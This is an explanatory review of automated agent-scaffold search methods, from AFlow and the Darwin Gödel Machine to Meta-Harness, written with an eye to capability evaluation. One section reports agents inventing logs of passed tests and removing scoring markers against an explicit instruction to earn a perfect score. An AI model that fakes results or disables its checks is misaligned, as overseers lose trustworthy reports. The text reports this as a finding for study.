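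A search can miss such an agent even when its search space includes it, as the MGSM row of the table shows. The program that scored 67.5% was a legal Python function in both searches, but the seeded search's best agent scored 53.4% with the same meta-agent, framework and 30 rounds. An evaluator who had run only the seeded search, and trusted its result because the search space was large, would have underestimated the model's maximum by at least 10 points, even after allowing for sampling error.

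Hu and colleagues suggest that the seed designs narrowed the range of ideas the meta-agent tried. Chance may also have contributed, since El and colleagues found that MGSM results varied by several points between searches. That would weaken the case for starting with an empty archive, but 53.4% would still be a poor estimate of the maximum, because one run can't reliably show what the model can do if results vary that much.

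### How AFlow works

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also represents scaffolds as code but searches more methodically. Its workflows are made of nodes, each a single model call with four settings: the model, prompt, temperature and output format. Ordinary Python code connects the nodes, so a workflow can loop, branch or run several calls in parallel. AFlow fixes the model, temperature and format, and searches over the prompts and the connecting code.

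To speed up the search, the meta-agent can use seven ready-made building blocks called operators. One generates an answer, one formats it, and one reviews and revises it. "Ensemble" picks the most consistent of several answers, "Programmer" writes and runs Python, and "Test" runs a program on test cases and tries to repair it if it fails. "Custom" is a plain model call with a prompt the meta-agent writes.

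AFlow searches for workflows with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs, which explores a tree of possibilities and returns most often to the promising branches. Each point in the tree is a complete workflow, and each branch is one edit to it.

1. Run a blank template, consisting of a single model call, five times on a fifth of the benchmark. Keep the problems on which its scores vary most as the search set.
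2. Choose a parent from the three best workflows so far and the blank template.
3. Give the meta-agent the parent's code, the edits that earlier rounds tried on it and how they turned out, and logs of the parent's answers beside the expected ones. The meta-agent makes one edit, such as adding an operator or rewriting a prompt.
4. Run the new workflow five times on the search set and average the scores.
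5. Record the edit and its success or failure with the parent, where the meta-agent will see it if the search returns there. This is the step that tree search calls back-propagation.
6. Stop after 20 rounds, or earlier if the three best workflows have not improved for five rounds in a row.

The rule for choosing a parent mixes an even lottery with one that favours high scores. If there are *n* candidates and candidate *i* has the score *s*(*i*), its chance of selection is

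*P*(*i*) = *λ*/*n* + (1 − *λ*) × *w*(*i*) / (the sum of all *n* weights), with *w*(*i*) = exp(*α* × (*s*(*i*) − the best score)).

A higher *λ* makes the choice more even, and a higher *α* favours the top candidate more strongly. Zhang and colleagues give *λ* = 0.2 and *α* = 0.4 in the main text, but *λ* = 0.4 and *α* = 0.2 in an appendix.

### A short search with invented numbers

The following search on mathematics problems is made up, but it follows AFlow's rules.

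| Round | Parent | Edit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | blank template | 50% |
| 2 | round 1 | write and run Python | 58% |
| 3 | round 2 | add a reviewer that rewrites answers | 54% |
| 4 | round 2 | choose among three answers | 61% |
| 5 | round 1 | turn the problem into equations first | 52% |
| 6 to 9 | rounds 2 and 4 | various | all below 54% |

In round 4 the search went back to the workflow from round 2. The meta-agent had the result showing that the reviewer had lowered the score, and it tried an ensemble instead. Round 5 began with four candidates, with scores of 61, 58, 54 and 50. With scores in percentage points, the formula gives them selection chances of about 63%, 23%, 9% and 6%. With scores as fractions, such as 0.61, it would give all four almost the same chance. The random draw picked the blank template, and the meta-agent started a new branch, which scored 52%.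 Nothing in rounds 5 to 9 entered the top three, so the search stopped and returned the workflow from round 4.

Suppose that adding an equation solver to the workflow from round 5 would have raised its score to 70%. AFlow would not have found this by building on that workflow, because a workflow outside the top three can't become a parent. A fresh start from the template has to reach the top three with its first edit, or the search abandons it. This gets harder as the leading workflows improve.

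### A real search on MATH

Zhang and colleagues published the log of a search on hard problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The template scored 48.7%. Adding the Programmer operator in round 2 raised the score to 52.4%, an ensemble in round 3 raised it to 52.8%, and a more detailed worked solution in round 5 raised it to 55.1%. At least fourteen more rounds did not improve the score further.

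The meta-agent's descriptions of its edits suggest that this plateau arose because it had run short of ideas, although the scores alone could also mean that GPT-4o-mini was near its limit. The meta-agent proposed adding an ensemble to the round 2 workflow three times, in nearly the same words, and the three versions scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%. It described the winning edit almost identically to two others, which scored 53.8% and 50.4%. At least three rounds produced workflows that scored zero. The search returned to the blank template once, in round 8, where the new branch scored 43.4% and went no further.

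The log also undercuts the theoretical argument by Zhang and colleagues that AFlow can get from any workflow to any other, and so avoid local optima, because the meta-agent has some chance of proposing any valid edit. They add that AFlow reaches the best performance in a finite number of rounds if the meta-agent always has some chance of finding an improvement, but that number can be enormous. If an edit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being found in each round, a 20-round search has only about a 0.2% chance of finding it.

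### AFlow's results

AFlow's main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the meta-agent and GPT-4o-mini inside the workflows. The strongest hand-built method on average was self-consistency, which samples five chains of thought and combines the answers. Zhang and colleagues also ran Meta Agent Search with the same two models for 30 rounds. All scores below come from held-out problems.

| Benchmark | One model call | Self-consistency | Meta Agent Search | AFlow |
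|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 68.1 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH (hard problems) | 48.6 | 50.4 | 35.4 | 56.2 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 80.3 |

AFlow's headline gain of 5.7% over hand-built methods is relative, and its average score is 4.3 points higher. MBPP accounts for well over a third of that difference. The best workflow on MBPP writes three programs, picks one, runs it on the first of the problem's own test cases and repairs the program if it fails. The hand-built methods had no way to run that test. Such feedback is a legitimate part of a scaffold, and an attacker would use it too, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain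 came from the search and how much from being able to run the test.

The Meta Agent Search column is harder to believe. The search starts with an archive of working designs, so it should rarely end up 18 points below a single model call, as it did on MBPP. A weak search might explain some of the shortfall, but a set-up problem also seems likely. *FlowMAS* (2026), which introduces a later search method, compares AFlow and Meta Agent Search using other models, and AFlow leads by about 8 points on average in two sets of results. The ranking therefore appears sound, even if the 13-point gap in the table is too large. FlowMAS scores about 6 points above the average of the automated methods it was compared with.

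AFlow found a workflow for HumanEval using GPT-4o-mini, and Zhang and colleagues then ran it with DeepSeek-V2.5. It solved 93.9% of the held-out problems for a total of about 3 cents. A single call to GPT-4o per problem gave the same score for 64 cents, so the workflow cost 4.55% as much by their calculation. The detailed figures therefore show a tie at this price, although Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract that smaller models outperform GPT-4o. Two other combinations scored higher than the single GPT-4o calls, at 5.92% and 8.05% of the cost, but by less than a point, or about one problem in 131. GPT-4o reached 96.2% when it ran the same workflow as DeepSeek-V2.5.

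These figures leave out the cost of the search. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports that one AFlow search cost about $44 at the recommended settings. At that price, the savings over GPT-4o would cover the search after roughly 9,500 problems. El and colleagues estimate that their version of Meta Agent Search breaks even after about 15,000 questions on two benchmarks, and they found no break-even point on two others.

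For capability testing, a more useful comparison in the same data is between self-consistency and AFlow's workflow, both using GPT-4o-mini on HumanEval. Self-consistency scored 91.6% and cost 18 cents, while AFlow's workflow scored 94.7% and cost 5 cents. The better score did not come from using more compute, at least on this benchmark.

### Differences between the two searches

Meta Agent Search has a wider search space than AFlow. Its meta-agent writes a whole new function each round and can set the temperature and role of every call. AFlow's meta-agent makes one edit at a time, with a fixed model and temperature and a limit of 10 on the complexity of the workflow. AFlow's best workflows are short Python functions, so Meta Agent Search could have written them, apart from details of the tools. AFlow still did better with the same models, which suggests that these systems are limited by the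 quality of their proposals and not by the range of programs they can express.

Meta Agent Search and AFlow also differ in what they keep in memory. Meta Agent Search puts every earlier design into the prompt in full, with its score but no record of what went wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that as this code accumulates, it becomes hard for the meta-agent to search for higher-scoring designs. AFlow's prompt includes only the chosen parent design, the outcome of each edit to it, and examples of its answers. This more selective memory probably helps, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap between them to memory.

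AFlow's starting point looks more neutral than a set of hand-built seeds, but its prompt also contains design ideas. When Zhang and colleagues removed the operators in a test on GSM8K, AFlow still reached 93.1% and produced a workflow that solved each problem in three ways and compared the answers. They present this as an independent discovery of the ensemble, but the meta-agent's standing instructions name ensembles and explain how they work. On MBPP, one of AFlow's workflows closely resembled a published hand-built design that generates extra tests before running the code. Both cases fit the worry that a meta-agent mostly recombines methods people have already described, which would make the best score it finds a weak guide to what an inventive attacker might achieve.

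### Later variants and re-tests

*AgentSquare* (2024) builds agents from interchangeable modules, evolves and recombines them, and uses a model to predict which combinations are worth testing. *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (MaAS, 2025) learns a probability distribution over designs and samples a different one for each question, so an easy question can get a short workflow. *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) used AFlow to produce 28,568 workflows.

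Newer tests have re-examined the early gains. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) had a single agent carry out AFlow's workflows in one continuous conversation, and it matched or slightly exceeded the original versions at lower cost. Automatically designed workflows still clearly beat the hand-built ones, so the gain seems to come from the sequence of steps and not from dividing them among several agents. *Agent-UCT* (2026) compared AFlow's way of proposing edits with another tree search within a closed set of 61,344 workflows. At the two larger budgets, the other search did better in all five paired runs, so AFlow had missed better workflows even in a space small enough to list. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) audits the gains of more recent searches.

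Both original experiments used tasks that an agent can answer in one go, such as a sum, a short program or a question about a passage. Hu and colleagues suggest multi-step work in complex environments for future research. Dangerous capabilities such as hacking mostly require that kind of work, and researchers have since applied scaffold search to a hacking agent.

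## Experiments in which coding agents rewrite their own code

In Meta Agent Search and AFlow, the meta-agent stays the same throughout the search, however good its designs become. If the agent being designed can write software, it can replace the meta-agent and modify its own code, so each improvement may help it make the next one.

The idea is older than language models. *Goedel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. The proof must also show that making the change now is better than continuing to search for another. A Gödel machine would therefore reject a small gain that prevented a larger one, provided the difference could be proved. Schmidhuber showed that its rewrites are globally optimal within the limits of mathematical proof. A working version for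 agent scaffolds would do much to establish the upper bound on capability needed to argue that a model can't do something.

In practice, nobody can prove that a change to a language-model agent will help. For example, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool may help one agent and confuse another, depending on the model's training. Instead of requiring a proof, they have the agent change its own code, then run the new version on programming tasks and compare the scores. This makes self-rewriting practical but gives up the guarantee that each change is an improvement, and they acknowledge that a search guided by test results may get stuck in a local optimum.

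### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The seed design is a plain coding agent with two tools, a command line and an editor that can only display or overwrite whole files. In the main experiment it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each of 80 iterations then tries to produce one new agent:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. Diagnose a failure. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed and the hidden tests for that task. It then describes one general improvement in the form of a software feature request.
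3. Have the parent carry out the request on its own code, which creates the new agent.
4. Test the new agent in stages. It gets 10 tasks at first, and 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that scores above 40% and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140.
5. Add the agent to the archive if it can still edit code, however low its score.

The rule in step 1 gives agent *i*, with score *α*(*i*) and *n*(*i*) working children, the weight

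*w*(*i*) = 1/(1 + exp(−10 × (*α*(*i*) − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*(*i*)),

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. An agent that solves half its tasks and already has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to build on the weaker agent.

In step 2, the diagnosing model could pass on the answers it sees in the hidden tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no sign of memorised solutions.

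### What the archive and self-modification added

The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks used in the search, up from 20.0% for the seed design. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in six languages, with o3-mini solving the tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the search tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The seed scored about the same on both sets, so the best agent's seven-point drop is probably due to the optimizer's curse. The 50.0% on SWE-bench may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

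Part of the improvement came from repairing a weak starting point. The agents gave themselves an editor that could show selected lines and replace a piece of text. Later versions made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best one, a form of test-time scaling that raises the cost of each task. The final agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced.

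Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the method. One kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive. Another had the seed agent make every modification, much as Meta Agent Search uses a fixed meta-agent. A third kept the archive but always modified the agent with the highest score.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
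| Greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The greedy run used the same frozen model and the same number of iterations as the full method, but its best agent scored ten points lower on SWE-bench. This may be because the full run's best agent descended from two agents, created at iterations 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. A greedy search would have abandoned both. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by Sakana AI, which took part in the research, describes weaker ancestors like these as instrumental in later breakthroughs.

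The comparison is not entirely fair, though, and some of the gap may come from extra spending. A SWE-bench run of the full method took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the versions without an archive or without self-modification cost around $10,000 each. Chance is a less likely explanation, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the full method averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Few groups can afford long runs at these prices, and on a small budget a search over full code can do worse than one over a narrower space.

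### Transfer to other models

Zhang and colleagues then put other models into the finished scaffolds. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks with the seed design and 59.5% with the scaffold that the search had found using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An evaluator who relied on the seed design would have concluded that the newer model was no better at programming than the old one. The same scaffold raised o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%.

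The Polyglot scaffold improved other models' scores much less. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%, a gain of about three tasks out of 225 each. The researchers count this as further evidence that the improvements generalise, but differences this small could easily be noise. The search may mostly have fixed problems specific to o3-mini.

Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent from the Polyglot search. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the seed agent.

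The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and the agents can't edit the outer loop, which chooses parents, diagnoses failures, runs the tests and maintains the archive. Zhang and colleagues envisage later versions that would rewrite their own training code. Such a system would no longer measure the most a fixed model can be made to do, because the model would change during the search.

### A perfect score from a disabled check

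The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced a score that did not measure ability. Some agents invented records of tool use, such as a log showing that tests had passed when the agent had never run them. The log became part of the agent's input, so the agent later treated the false results as real. The researchers then gave the system the goal of reducing these inventions, and scored each agent with a check that relied on special markers in its tool records.

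In many cases the system proposed real solutions. In others, Sakana AI reports, it removed the markers despite an explicit instruction not to, and one agent got a perfect score this way. The researchers caught this because the archive keeps every change to the code.

Fresh tasks would not have exposed the problem, since an agent that disables the check gets a good score on any task. The best score found is a lower bound on real ability only if the agent cannot tamper with the scoring code. Cheating can also lead to an underestimate. If the search keeps building on agents that cheat, it has fewer rounds left for real improvements, and an evaluator who later discards the false scores may be left with a weak design.

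### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison built a similar system, SICA, at about the same time (*A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, 2025). Its search is greedy, meaning that the best agent so far always makes the next modification. The score used to choose the best agent gives half its weight to benchmark accuracy and a quarter each to low cost and high speed.

SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53% over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000. The score fluctuated along the way and was 47% at iteration 9, 27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14. Robeyns and colleagues point out that a five-minute time limit held down the early scores, and that much of the initial gain came from faster file editing. They also found that the first ideas in a run strongly influenced later ones. If the agent began with a poor idea, such as an elaborate way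 of caching open files, it tended to keep proposing variations of it.

SICA hardly improved on competition mathematics and GPQA. Much of the reasoning was done by o3-mini, which by itself scores 87% and 79%, respectively, at its highest effort setting. The whole agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the added reasoning steps disrupted the model's own reasoning. Unless the effort settings explain the difference, a plain call to o3-mini would have given a better lower bound on what the model can do than the self-improvement run.

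### An agent's score and its potential for improvement

SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both assume that a better coding agent is a better starting point for further changes. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption. After each search, it compared every agent's score with the best score among that agent's descendants.

An agent's own score correlated only weakly with how good its descendants became. The correlation on SWE-bench Verified was 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and on Polyglot it was 0.27 and 0.38 respectively, so an agent's score accounted for only about 8% to 20% of the variation. These figures are rough. Noise in the scores lowers them, but high-scoring agents also get more children, which raises them because the best of many children tends to beat the best of a few.

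Wang and colleagues propose judging each agent by its whole lineage, meaning the agent and all its descendants. (They borrow the biologist's word "clade" for this.) The quantity they would like to know is

CMP(*a*) = the expected success rate of the best agent in *a*'s lineage when the search budget runs out.

CMP stands for clade-metaproductivity. Nobody can observe it during a search, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from the tests run so far:

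estimated CMP(*a*) = *S*(*a*) / (*S*(*a*) + *F*(*a*)),

where *S*(*a*) and *F*(*a*) are the numbers of tasks that all agents in the lineage have solved and failed. This estimate correlated much better with the best descendant's score, at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot, even after Wang and colleagues removed the test results most closely tied to that descendant.

Suppose agent A has solved 14 of 20 tasks, and its two children have solved 8 of 20 each. Agent B has solved 9 of 20, and its two children have solved 13 of 20 each. A greedy search would modify A again, because its score of 70% is the highest. The lineage estimates are 50% for A, 58% for B and 65% for each of B's children, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually continue with B's line.

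It says "usually" because the choice is partly random, using a method called Thompson sampling. For each agent, the program draws a possible success rate from the distribution

Beta(*τ*(1 + *S*(*a*)), *τ*(1 + *F*(*a*))),

and modifies the agent with the highest draw. If a lineage has had few tests, its distribution is wide and it sometimes gets a high draw, so the search doesn't write it off too early. The factor *τ* is the total budget divided by what remains of it. It grows as the search goes on, which narrows the distributions and makes the choice less random.

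The program also decides at each step whether to create a new agent or test an existing one on a single task. After *N* tests, it creates an agent only if the tree has at most *N*^0.6 agents, or about 55 after 800 tests. It chooses which agent to test by making the same kind of draw from each agent's own record. An agent that fails its first few tasks therefore doesn't use up a full round of tests.

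### Results of the Huxley-Gödel Machine

Wang and colleagues gave all three methods the same seed design and up to 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 modified the agents and GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder did the same jobs.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot | CPU-hours, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed design | 40.0% | 20.3% | |
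| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 347 |

The saving in computer time is large, but the lead in accuracy over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks on each benchmark. SICA also repeatedly ran into errors on SWE-bench and used less than half its tests.

A longer search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, raised GPT-5 mini's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the resulting agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its seed. SWE-agent, a leading hand-built scaffold, scored 39.6% with the same model. Wang and colleagues describe this as human-level agent design, which seems fair, but the margin over SWE-agent is one task out of 207.

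They also prove that a program with access to the true CMP could act as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that finding proofs takes no resources and that every modification takes the same amount. Under these conditions, the machine can choose correctly between a parent and its child just by comparing their CMP. The real program can only estimate CMP by averaging past test results, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will find the best agent.

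### Greedy search and local optima

Because an agent's score is only weakly linked to its potential, a search can stall while better designs are still within its reach. A greedy search uses its remaining rounds on the top-scoring agent. If that agent's descendants are poor, the selection rule alone can keep the best score found from rising. Weak meta-agents can make this worse by stopping early. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), a test of how well AI systems develop agents, found that the less successful systems often settled on a minimal design and stopped improving it, a pattern it calls design local optima.

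Judging whole lineages solves only part of this problem. The search can judge an agent without children only by its own score, so it may never modify a promising newcomer that scores low. Even an agent's true CMP applies only to this search's way of modifying agents, and another way might improve the same agent much more.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents but changes the evidence that an agent sees before it edits itself. The older method shows the agent the transcript of one failed task. The new one can also show it transcripts from two tasks, to help it find a recurring fault, or a transcript of an agent from another lineage attempting the same task.

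Each search used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the same seed design, 24 modifications and 200 tests. On about 60 Polyglot tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, while the new method raised it to 93.2%. An evaluator who took 77.9% as the model's maximum would have been 15 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 73.3% and the new method 78.3%, a difference of three tasks. Liu and colleagues caution that they ran few independent repeats, but a test on the full Polyglot benchmark confirmed the ranking.

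The older method's Polyglot agent also transferred badly. On a subset of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, it scored 13.3%, compared with 16.7% for the seed design and 26.7% for the new method's agent.

### Hyperagents and editable improvement procedures

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents can't change the researcher-written procedure that turns a failure into a request for a new feature. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this procedure editable in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is one program containing an agent that solves tasks and a meta-agent that modifies the program, including the meta-agent's own code. The weights, tasks, scoring code and number of rounds stay fixed. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents is fixed too.

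Hyperagents did no better than the Darwin Gödel Machine at programming. Across five runs, their median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, slightly below the 30.7% that the Darwin Gödel Machine had reached. They brought benefits on other kinds of task, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper. On held-out papers, hyperagents reached a median of 71%, compared with 0% for a version with a fixed meta-agent and 59% for a Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand. The difference from the adapted version was not statistically significant. The seed design had also scored 0% because it gave its answers in the wrong format, even though the model could already judge papers to some extent.

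In one robotics task, agents had to write a reward function, the formula that determines which behaviour a learning program reinforces, so that a simulated four-legged robot would raise its body as high as possible. The adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often produced agents whose robots learned to stand tall, which is a local optimum, while the hyperagents' robots almost always learned to jump.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much depends on the meta-agent alone. They gave it 50 rounds to develop an agent that grades solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and did not let it modify itself. The median best score was 0% with the original meta-agent and 62% with one that had evolved on paper review and robotics, although both started with the same task agent. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model couldn't grade mathematics.

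The evolved meta-agent mainly saved time. When the researchers allowed 200 rounds and let the meta-agents edit themselves, the search that started from the original meta-agent reached 61% and the one that started from the evolved meta-agent reached 64%, a difference within the margin of error. A third search, which began with a hand-built grader that scored 67%, reached 70%. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the first two searches had not reached a ceiling, despite their similar scores. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

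### Self-improvement without test scores

Other recent systems reduce the role of test scores. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), a model makes pairwise comparisons, and the resulting ranking determines which agents become parents. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removes task scores from the search altogether. In each generation, its system, ELITE, writes several modified versions of the current agent, inspects their code, and combines the compatible changes into one new agent. Automatic checks confirm that the program still runs, but no agent attempts a benchmark task until the search is over.

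On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took 8.8 times as long as ELITE, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3% but took 3.2 times as long. The task scores that guided those two searches therefore added at most about three points in this comparison. Most of the gain seems to have come from what the model already knew about building coding agents.

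This makes the close agreement between the three methods hard to interpret. Scores of 86% to 88% may be near the maximum for this model and these tasks. But if all three searches draw on the same knowledge of agent design, they will tend to find similar scaffolds and miss the same better ones.

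## Experiments that search over whole scaffolds using full execution records

ELITE improved its agents without running any tasks during the search. Other researchers in 2026 instead gave the meta-agent far more evidence from test runs. Earlier meta-agents received little beyond old designs, their scores and a few logs. In the newer systems, the meta-agent is a coding agent that can choose what to read from the code, scores and execution logs of all earlier candidates.

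### How Meta-Harness works

In March 2026, Lee and colleagues released Meta-Harness, which tries to get the best performance a fixed model can achieve. Its meta-agent is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only around the start of 2026, after coding agents improved a lot.

Each candidate gets a folder with its source code, scores and logs of prompts, tool calls, model outputs and changes to the agent's memory. Testing one candidate can produce up to 10 million tokens, while earlier text optimisers worked with 100 to 30,000 tokens per step. No model can take in that much at once, so the meta-agent searches the folders with ordinary command-line tools. In a run on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, it read a median of 82 files per round, split about equally between earlier candidates' code and logs.

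After reading, the meta-agent writes one or more new scaffolds, each a single Python file. A quick check rejects files that don't load or respond properly. A separate program scores the rest on the search set and stores the results in new folders. The meta-agent can start from any earlier design or from none, because Meta-Harness has no rule for choosing parents. A typical run produces about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds.

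The search can return a Pareto frontier instead of a single best scaffold. A scaffold is on the frontier if no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. For example, a scaffold with 45% accuracy that uses 10,000 tokens can share the frontier with one that scores 48% and uses 40,000. A scaffold that scores 44% and uses 20,000 is excluded because the first is more accurate and uses fewer tokens. An evaluator can use the frontier to find the best score the search found for each token budget.

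### Results on text classification and mathematics

In the first experiment, GPT-OSS-120B had to match legal cases to criminal charges, symptoms to diseases, and chemical products to the reactants that make them. The scaffold stored labelled examples and selected which to show the model. The search tried 40 candidate scaffolds. On test questions not used in the search, the chosen scaffold scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-built design.

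More than two-thirds of that gain came from the legal cases, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On the chemistry questions, accuracy fell from 16% to 14%. The chosen scaffold first lists every possible label, then shows one relevant example of each, then adds pairs of similar examples with different labels. Lee and colleagues also ran it on nine datasets not used in the search, where it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE. The scaffold's advantage therefore carried over to new datasets, though it was smaller there.

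In the mathematics experiment, the scaffold could look up examples in a collection of more than 500,000 solved problems. The search tried 109 ways of choosing examples, using 250 olympiad problems to compare them. Lee and colleagues then tested the selected method on 200 new problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Across five models, it raised the average score from 34.1% without look-up to 38.8%. Lee and colleagues call all five models held-out, but they had used GPT-OSS-20B to select the method, so only four were held out.

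Most of this gain came from having access to the collection of solved problems. Ordinary keyword search over the collection averaged 37.5%, and a standard retriever that supplied five examples averaged 38.1%. The scaffold search scored 0.7 points higher than the better of these, a difference too small to distinguish from chance on 200 problems.

### Terminal-Bench 2 and a late improvement

On Terminal-Bench 2, Lee and colleagues searched and scored on the same 89 tasks because they thought the benchmark was too small to split, but they checked the scaffolds' code for text copied from particular tasks. With Opus 4.6, the best scaffold they found scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built design from which the search started. A rival scaffold had a listed score of 81.8% with the same model. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta-Harness scored 37.6% and the next-best listed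 agent scored 35.5%. Both leads amount to at most two tasks, and the optimizer's curse could explain them.

The log of this search is more informative than the final score. The starting design scored 64.4% in the search's own tests, and the first six rounds all produced worse designs. The meta-agent had combined repairs to the control code with a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself. In round 3, it worked out that the prompt was making agents delete files they still needed. Further changes to the control code also failed. In round 7, it left the existing code alone and added about 80 lines that list the machine's installed languages, tools and files before the model's first turn. This produced the best result up to that point.

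A rule that stopped the search after five rounds without improvement would have returned the starting design, and the evaluator would have missed the better idea that the meta-agent had two rounds later.

### What the meta-agent sees

Lee and colleagues also ran the text-classification search with less information. In all three versions, the meta-agent saw the earlier code and scores, and the tested model was GPT-OSS-120B.

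| Information beyond code and scores | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Summaries written by a model | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Full execution logs | 50.0% | 56.7% |

With full logs, the median candidate beat the best candidate from either of the other searches. These are search-set scores, so the optimizer's curse inflates them, and the chosen scaffold scored 48.6% on test questions, well below the search-set score of 56.7%. But this inflation affects all three searches and can't easily explain a 15-point gap. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison seems to rest on one run of each search.

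The search whose meta-agent saw only code and scores reached 41.3%, which an evaluator might have taken as roughly the most this model could do. A control that drew independent variations on the starting designs did slightly better, at 44.2%. El and colleagues had also found that a history of only code and scores could do harm. The history apparently helps when it shows why the designs failed.

Lee and colleagues report that rewriting the meta-agent's instructions improved their searches more than changing the number of rounds or candidates did. The best score found can therefore rise because someone has improved the meta-agent's instructions or its access to logs, even though the tested model is the same.

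### Agentic Harness Engineering

In Meta-Harness, the meta-agent is often a stronger model than the one under test. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead used GPT-5.4 for every role, which meant solving the tasks, analysing the logs and editing the scaffold. The seed design had only a command line. The scaffold's parts, such as prompts, tools, memory and the code that intervenes between steps, are in separate files, so the meta-agent can change one part, or undo a change to it, without affecting the rest.

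In each round, the model attempts every task at least twice. An analysing agent writes a report on each task and an overview of them all, with the original logs available for checking. The meta-agent then edits the scaffold and records which tasks it expects each edit to fix and which it might break. The next round tests these predictions, and the system reverses edits that didn't work.

Ten rounds of search took about 32 hours and raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex, OpenAI's hand-built coding agent, scored 71.9%. The 77.0% probably overstates the scaffold's true success rate, because it is the best score from any round and the search used all 89 of the benchmark's tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which the search had not used, the score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks in 500, though the scaffold used 12% fewer tokens.

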